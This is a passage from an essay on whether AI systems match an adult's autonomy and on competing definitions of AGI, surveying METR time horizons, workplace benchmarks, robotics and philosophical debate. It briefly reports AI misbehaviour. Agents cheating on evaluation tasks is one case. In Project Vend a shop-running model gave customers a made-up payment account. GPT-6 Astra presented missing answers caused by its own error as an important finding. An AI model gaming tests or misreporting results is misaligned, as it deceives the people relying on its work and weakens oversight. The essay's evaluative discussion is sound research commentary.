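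Formosa and colleagues could answer that the bacterium has something at stake, because it dies if it fails to find food, whereas the agent loses nothing if the shop refuses to pay. This is true and may be why so many people feel that the bacterium's goal is its own. But having something at stake is not one of the three requirements Formosa and colleagues began with, and it affects who benefits from the behaviour more than how flexible the behaviour is.

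Other philosophers treat agency as a matter of degree. Leonard Dung describes an agent by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans and whether it acts for reasons. Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, can meet the conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can, in some sense, act for reasons.

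Chai and Railton similarly list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, judging what each possible action is likely to be worth, deciding, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this more or less independently. Even a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a low but real profile across these capacities. So does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. They see little reason not to call either an agent, as long as its limits are kept in mind. An agent that can claim a refund has a much higher profile than both, though it still depends on people for its goals.

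This approach is more useful for measuring how far machines are from human-scale autonomy. Concluding that no present system is an agent would put the vacuum cleaner and the dot in the same category, and would not show whether next year's dot was any closer to the woman's level of autonomy.

Formosa and colleagues are more convincing about autonomy in the full sense. They require an autonomous agent to set its own goals, to have a real choice and to reflect critically on its values. They illustrate the second requirement with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man trapped in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has options, but too few to be directing his own life. Many AI agents are similarly limited, with one website and one form to work with. But developers set these limits and can widen them by adding tools, so whether an agent meets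 this requirement depends partly on what its developers permit.

The third requirement is harder to meet. Formosa and colleagues compare present AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' values and the systems cannot revise them. Everyone gets their first values from other people, but people can revise them, and dots have shown no sign that they can. If the woman's father died, a dot could tell her that she no longer needed to keep Wednesdays free for his appointments and suggest ways to fill them. She might change her own goals, for example by giving up bookkeeping to train as a nurse.

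Formosa and colleagues leave open the possibility that future systems will have a limited form of moral agency, even without consciousness. Their case against present systems therefore does not rule out that a machine could one day do everything the woman does, including changing her mind about what her life is for.

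## How wide a range of activity can present systems manage unaided?

No published test follows a machine through a whole week like the woman's. Researchers have tested parts of such a week, mostly tasks done on a computer, and the results vary so much that a single score would be misleading.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes at a given success rate. The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps:

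1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the result is four hours, because four is twice two and half of eight.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
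4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β controls how steeply the curve falls:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Suppose *h* is four hours and β is 1. The agent then has a 50 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task, an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a sixteen-hour task.

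A 40-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work without supervision. METR finds that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. In a long task the steps depend on one another, as when someone repairs a complicated program and each fix exposes another fault.

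The people whose completion times are used to measure task length start each task without background, as a new employee or a freelancer would. An experienced insurance claims worker knows which insurers reject a claim the first time and what to change before sending it again. A job that takes her an hour might take a newcomer a day, so an agent that can do a newcomer's day of work may be replacing only an hour of hers.

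METR's tasks are also a narrow sample of paid work. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR found that time horizons in other fields have grown similarly but are at different levels, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### From four minutes to a working week

METR published its latest results, on the public models most relevant to AI research, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. For comparison, the first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the fifth from Cotra's *I underestimated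 AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
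| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | |

METR changed its tasks before the last measurement, so the final row is not strictly comparable with the others, but the growth is far too large for that change to explain. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown almost 700-fold since GPT-4, or between nine and ten doublings.

The horizon's measured doubling time depends on the starting year. METR first reported a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the tasks it introduced in January 2026, the horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Forecasters extrapolate this trend, but it also shows how quickly statements about what agents cannot do go out of date.

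A tenfold increase represents more progress in some parts of the table than in others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get harder for machines at a steady rate as they take people longer. Tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for machines as they get longer. An AI system therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement, and the later growth represents more progress than the multiplier suggests.

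### Why the horizons are getting harder to measure

METR has trouble finding tasks that the best models fail. Its January 2026 collection had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When a model passes nearly everything, its time horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change it a lot. That is why Cotra, who works at METR, gave such a wide range for Opus 4.6. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

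The November update added much longer tasks, which removes the ceiling but makes the human times less certain. Faisal reports that most of these times are estimates. Paying several experts to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these uncertain human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon would become 17 or 92 hours. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for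 any particular number of hours.

### When half is not good enough

A 50 per cent success rate is low for most of what the woman does. The dental practice would not keep her if half her batches of bills contained errors.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a horizon from one success rate to another in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, counted in human time, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. Success would then decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50 per cent horizon as its half-life:

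chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

To find the longest task that an agent completes with probability *p*, one solves this for *t*, which gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*). An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have these horizons at stricter standards:

| Success rate | log₂(1/*p*) | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80 per cent | 0.322 | about 13 hours |
| 90 per cent | 0.152 | about 6 hours |
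| 99 per cent | 0.0145 | 35 minutes |

If Ord is right, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a week will succeed almost every time only on tasks that take about half an hour or less.

METR's measurements suggest that the drop is steeper at first than Ord's formula predicts. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure is 27, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, for which the formula predicts 44 minutes at 80 per cent, but METR measured 25, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. If performance fell off at the same rates for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, its 80 per cent horizon would be between about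 four and seven hours, not the 13 that the formula predicts.

The formula also does not account for how failures cluster on particular tasks. METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. If GPT-5 had a constant chance of failure per hour, it would have had mixed results on almost every task, since the chance of six passes or six failures in a row on any one task would have been at most about 7 per cent. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Most of its failures came from tasks it could not do, and only some came from bad luck.

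Giving each task its own failure rate would fix much of what is wrong with Ord's model. Easy tasks would then succeed even when they were very long, while a few hard ones would fail early and lower the 80 per cent horizon. If failures were random, a user would have to check every job, but if they cluster, she can learn that an agent always manages the insurance forms and always gets the monthly reconciliation wrong, and hand over only the forms. An agent working unaided would have to identify for itself which tasks it can't do reliably.

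METR's curve is not a reliable guide to a 99 per cent horizon. The curve that fits Opus 4.5 at 50 and 80 per cent would give about seven seconds, which is hard to take seriously, while Ord's formula would give about four minutes. METR does not publish such figures because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because one broken task could change the answer. Some of a parent's tasks, such as keeping a toddler away from the road, require far better than 99 per cent reliability, which present measurements cannot assess.

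### Work that no program can mark

Automatic scoring keeps METR's main measurements objective, but it excludes much of the work people are paid to do. The November update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

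The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are consistent only if a design can barely clear METR's bar and still not be worth using. The best designs were probably borderline useful, and they were much better than those of 2025.

One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check millions of answers. It works less well for choosing a research topic, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was right. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR's collection still has too few of them to support a separate trend line.

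OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own research work. When staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents complete 46 per cent of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On Ord's model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should finish about 95 per cent of three-hour tasks. The results also vary with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

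Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks such figures discredit the usual charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the companies' internal results with estimates that extend METR's measurements to newer models. At an 80 per cent success rate, those estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

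Naam is right that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to messy ones, and METR agrees. But an 80 per cent success rate is a demanding standard for tasks that busy employees hand over. Some of those tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and others may leave out something the agent needed to know. If one in five delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80 per cent, however short the tasks were. METR's figures measure something closer to the agents' ability under good conditions. The internal figures measure how well agents and offices work together, and the woman's week has more in common with those office conditions.

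### Doing somebody's job

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and considered a task automated only if a model met all of them.

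In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those pieces of work. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A person might also have set the limit too low, but an experienced researcher would have been suspicious of the result.

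Fable 5.1 had more trouble with taste. Epoch gave it many examples of the house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a cluttered one, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple chart.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. This result understates what the models can do, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt and that Epoch now partly automates in its daily work. If a test drops the tasks that machines have mastered, it will keep showing failure until very few tasks are left.

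Machines have improved at freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested agents on real projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the index covers 240 projects in 23 fields. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each score about 21 per cent.

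No other measurement of paid work has changed so much in a year. In 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have said that agents could not do freelance work at all. The same reader reports that 45.6 per cent of the early failures were poor-quality work and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed. The best agent now matches a professional on two projects out of five, though a client would still have to work out which projects those were.

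Fable 5.2 can score 41.3 per cent on one test and still fail the other because the tests require different things. A freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, and ends when the client accepts the result. The agent only has to match what one freelancer handed in, which may have been mediocre. Epoch's employees have to gather the context themselves and meet every requirement, including unwritten ones. The woman's job at the dental practice is more like an Epoch employee's. Neither test includes work that requires someone to be in the room, such as looking after a nervous patient at the front desk.

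### Using a computer and getting through a day

The woman does much of her paperwork in programs designed for people, with menus, buttons and pop-up windows. The OSWorld tests measure how well an agent can use a computer through such programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on the latest version, OSWorld 2.0, and took about 40 minutes a task in simulations. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

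An agent with this score could often fill in the form to contest a parking fine, which makes it useful to someone who checks the form before sending it. Acting alone, it would still fail on more than a quarter of such tasks. Some failures are harmless because the agent gets stuck. Others could be expensive, such as paying the fine twice, and a single percentage does not distinguish between the two kinds.

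Tests of separate tasks also don't measure how well a system can coordinate them. ORGWorld, a newer test, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 per cent.

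If each day were independent of the last, Fable 5.2 would get through a five-day week without a failed day about 16 per cent of the time (0.696⁵). People also have bad days at work but usually fix the problems the next morning, so a fairer test would run for several weeks and count how many problems the agent noticed and repaired. Models that seem similar in conversation differ greatly when they have to keep track of a whole day. A good score on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do so.

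### How often people still step in

AI may need a lot of human help that is not visible in the finished work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Only about one change in eight went through without such help, in a field where agents are unusually strong and the users are experts.

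The 88 per cent figure reflects more than the agent's ability. Some of the steering probably corrects mistakes, and some of it supplies decisions that only the humans are entitled to make, such as which feature the company wants. An engineer might change the agent's plan because a customer called that morning, even though the agent did nothing wrong. To learn how much of the figure reflects a lack of skill, DeepMind would have to let some changes go ahead without help and see how many turned out badly.

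In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. The company said it now had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Agents do a growing amount of the work between those decisions, but it is the decisions that most resemble the woman's choice about her job.

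### Running a shop for a month

Running a business tests whether an agent can sustain its work over time, because each week's mistakes affect the next week's money. *Project Vend* describes Anthropic's 2025 trial in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, selling snacks and other goods to employees. The model looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people from the company Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

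The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. None of these tasks is difficult, and a model that could write software could compare two prices. It failed because it did not stick to its purpose when someone friendly asked for a bargain.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly traded at a profit, though employees could still persuade them to make bad deals. Both phases used models that are now more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what a current agent would earn. They do show a difficulty that METR's programming tasks leave out, which is dealing with people who flatter the agent, lie to it or come back later with the same request in different words, as the woman's son does.

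### Housework in a strange kitchen

Robots have further to go, partly because every home is different. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes it had not been trained in. The model controlled two-armed robots on wheels as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms, for instance by putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. Training in about a hundred places made the model nearly as good in a new home as a version that had practised in that home. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cupboards that were hard to open.

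The comparison between the two versions is the most encouraging part because it suggests that a robot can learn what kitchens have in common and does not need separate preparation for each one, as Descartes's objection would imply. But tidying is among the easier chores because mistakes such as dropping a sock are easier to fix. A robot that overtightens a hose clamp may flood the floor.

Demonstrations of household robots need the same caution as DeepMind's code. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it planned to have employees guide the robot remotely through chores it could not yet do. A customer would get a clean kitchen either way, but when an employee guides the robot, a person deals with the unfamiliar room. Present robots may well do better than those of 2025. To show how much better, a company would have to publish results from many homes it did not choose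 and report how often a person took over.

### An adult's week against the evidence

Most of the measurements concern work on a computer, and so do some of the boldest claims. Latent Space reported when GPT-6 Astra came out that OpenAI's Greg Brockman has said AGI is here, but that depends on which definition one uses. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. He notes that it excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs.

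The table lists the evidence alongside the hours that Americans aged 35 to 44 spend on each activity. Blank cells mark activities with no established test of a machine acting alone. Those activities take nearly 12 hours a week, mostly spent looking after children and other members of the household. The evidence in the filled cells covers only part of each activity. The last row, deciding what to do next, has no hours because people do it during all their other activities.

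| Activity | Hours a week | Best evidence for machines acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work and looking for work | 33.8 | Software tasks that take a person about a week, at around 50 per cent success; 41.3 per cent of freelance projects; 69.6 per cent of simulated workdays; no model met Epoch's standard for employees |
| Running the household | 13.9 | In 2025, robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen, with errors |
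| Caring for household members | 8.6 | |
| Buying goods and using services | 5.0 | 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which covers only what a person can do on a computer |
| Volunteering, civic duties and religion | 1.2 | |
| Calls, post and messages | 0.8 | |
| Caring for people outside the household | 0.6 | |
| Classes and study | 0.6 | |
| Choosing among all of these, for years | | |

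## Is the question too badly defined to answer?

Someone could accept all of these measurements and still object that nobody has said exactly what a machine would have to do to match a person. People set the question aside for this reason, as Alan Turing did with a similar question in 1950.

### Turing's substitute

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began by asking "Can machines think?" but soon replaced the question with a game. He reasoned that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", it would have to be found by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

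A man, a woman and an interrogator play a game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and tries to identify the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked instead whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

Researchers can check the result of this game without agreeing on what thinking is. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that in a test there in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human.

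The drawback is that the game leaves out nearly everything except conversation. Turing intended this, because he did not want a machine to lose merely for lacking a human body. But of all the activities in the average week, his game most resembles the 0.8 hours of calls, post and messages. Even there it leaves out the consequences, such as whether the machine's advice about a parking fine turns out a month later to have been wrong. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the game also tends to show how easy people are to fool. GPT-4.5 gave a clear answer to Turing's new question, but did not answer the question about the woman's week.

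### What four definitions cover

Most of today's arguments are about artificial general intelligence. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article about military technology, and people have since defined it in many ways. Four definitions show how much the answer depends on which activities count.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This clearly covers the woman's job. It is less clear whether it covers the 28 hours a week spent on housework, care and shopping, because bathing a child is paid work for a nanny but not for the child's mother. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no definite economic value. They also doubt that the charter includes physical work, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

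Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system is general at a given level if it performs that well on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They rate autonomy on a separate scale.

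The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so "Competent AGI" is harder to reach than it sounds. The woman would not qualify, and she does not reach the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale by Morris and colleagues for recognising only two degrees of generality, narrow and general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more modest comparison, "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten parts, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and gives each part 10 points. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The test leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge.

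| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A machine with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, which sounds close to human, but a person who could form no new memories could not hold the woman's job or follow what was happening to her son at school. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's zero would make its total zero. The right method depends on what the machine is for. Adding suits a buyer who wants help with separate tasks, but multiplying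 is better when the machine has to manage alone, because a single missing ability can spoil the rest.

The definition by Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, covers the narrowest range of activities, only intellectual work on a computer. But it sets a high standard, that of most human experts.

### One model, four verdicts

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, gets a different verdict under each definition.

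| Definition | Role of autonomy | Verdict on Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Required | Not AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | Rated separately | At least "Emerging AGI", arguably "Competent AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not rated | No published score; below 100 unless it can store new memories as people do |
| Mollick | Not required | "Almost" AGI |

The result is clearest for the charter, which requires a system to do better than people at most work. Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a professional on only 41.3 per cent of freelance projects.

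The same figure suggests that the model is near the line between "Emerging" and "Competent". A system exactly as good as the median professional would match or beat a randomly chosen one about half the time. Many mental tasks are easier than freelance projects, so the model may well pass on most of them. But Morris and colleagues deliberately published no list of tasks and no pass mark, so nobody can be certain which level the model has reached.

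Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, much depends on whether notes count as memory. One of their tests is whether a system remembers a user's corrections and applies them later without a reminder. An agent with good notes might pass, but they want to measure the underlying ability, not a way of compensating for its absence, so they could reasonably refuse to give the agent the points.

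Mollick based his verdict on trying the model. He told it to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 in a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments planned to build. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce a first issue. The same plan from a team of his MBA students would have impressed Mollick. He stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would charge customers for a poor product, and he concluded that if AGI means running a business independently, "we are likely not there yet".

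He also asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model's first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

Mollick calls this combination "Jagged AGI". He had used the phrase in April 2025 for the models o3 and Gemini 2.5, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). "Jagged" then meant superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. By November 2026 it meant lapses of taste and judgement. The label is a poor measure of progress because it stayed the same while the models improved enormously.

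### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026). He emphasised the model's ability to operate ordinary software, such as spreadsheets and web forms. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

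Astra does not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter. It matched professionals on about 21 per cent of freelance projects, half the share that Fable 5.2 matched two months later. But Brockman's claim was softer than the headlines. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, and that people might later look back on Astra as the start of it.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus about Huang, but criticises Marcus for helping to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then arguing from a list of ten different requirements. Forrester thinks several of those requirements describe superintelligence.

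Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but a single failure would prove little, since plenty of adults cannot do a cartwheel or beat their children at a video game. Morris and colleagues expect that a general system would have to pass a very high proportion of tasks, though probably not all, because people's abilities are uneven too.

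Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against. She also said that the charter's definition rests on a judgement about which work is valuable, and that it gives care and ethical judgement, for example, less weight than production. Astra had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but the group behind the test said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

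People who had promoted the term AGI for years also disagreed. Musser interviewed three of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt almost anything a user described. Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text. Ben Goertzel found that Astra did his work faster but lacked a creative spark.

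None of them disputed what Astra could do, but they disagreed about what counts as AGI, and more testing would not settle that. Altman therefore had a point, as do Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term is a poor goal for the field. But some of the ideas the term has been used for may still be meaningful.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

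Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, had argued in the journal *Nature* in February that current language models are generally intelligent. The four of them work at UC San Diego in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

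1. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. No person knows everything or can do every mental task, so general intelligence cannot require it.
3. We should apply the same standards to machines.
4. Language models can hold a conversation, win gold medals in academic olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. They have not made revolutionary discoveries, but hardly any people have.
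5. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Critics object that language models lack agency. Chen and colleagues accept that these models do not form their own goals, and that even AI agents usually start only when a user prompts them. They reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

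In a reply published in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. If so, an oracle does not have it, and the comparison assumes the point in dispute. That criticism is fair, but the two sides agree about what the models do and disagree about whether to call it general intelligence. In the woman's week, somebody has to get up when water is dripping, and an oracle would do nothing until she asked it about the floor. Whichever side is right about the term, Chen and colleagues neither show nor claim that a machine has human-scale autonomy. Their description of agents is also slightly out of date, since OpenAI's dots now start some tasks unprompted.

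Daniel Story, another commenter, found an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call that standard biased towards humans when critics mention controlling a body. They argue that nobody would deny intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio. Story replies that such an alien might be intelligent and still fall short of doing almost all human cognitive tasks, if guiding a body is one of them. Fitting a hose by feel seems to be a cognitive task that involves guiding a body.

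The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci objected in *Nature* to treating people and language models as two black boxes. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. On this view, the mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need for intelligence as a further explanation. Establishing general intelligence would require showing that the mechanism cannot fully account for what a system does.

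This sets a condition that people might fail. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by how nerve cells work, we would not conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Knowing how developers train a model is also far from knowing how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci may still be right that evidence about mechanisms should affect what we call intelligent, but that doesn't affect whether a machine can look after a house.

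### Are people general?

Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. A few weeks earlier, in December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had said publicly that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people are highly specialised. He argued that we seem general to ourselves because we cannot imagine most of the problems we are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

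LeCun supported his view with a calculation about eyesight. About a million nerve fibres connect an eye to the brain. He treated each fibre as either on or off, and a visual task as a rule that gives "yes" or "no" for every possible pattern of fibres. Three fibres allow 2³ = 8 patterns and 2⁸ = 256 rules. With a million fibres, the number of patterns has about 301,000 digits, and the number of rules is 2 raised to the number of patterns. LeCun estimated that a few quadrillion bits would describe all the connections in a brain. The number of possible brains is therefore 2 raised to a number with only 16 digits, so brains can follow almost none of the possible rules.

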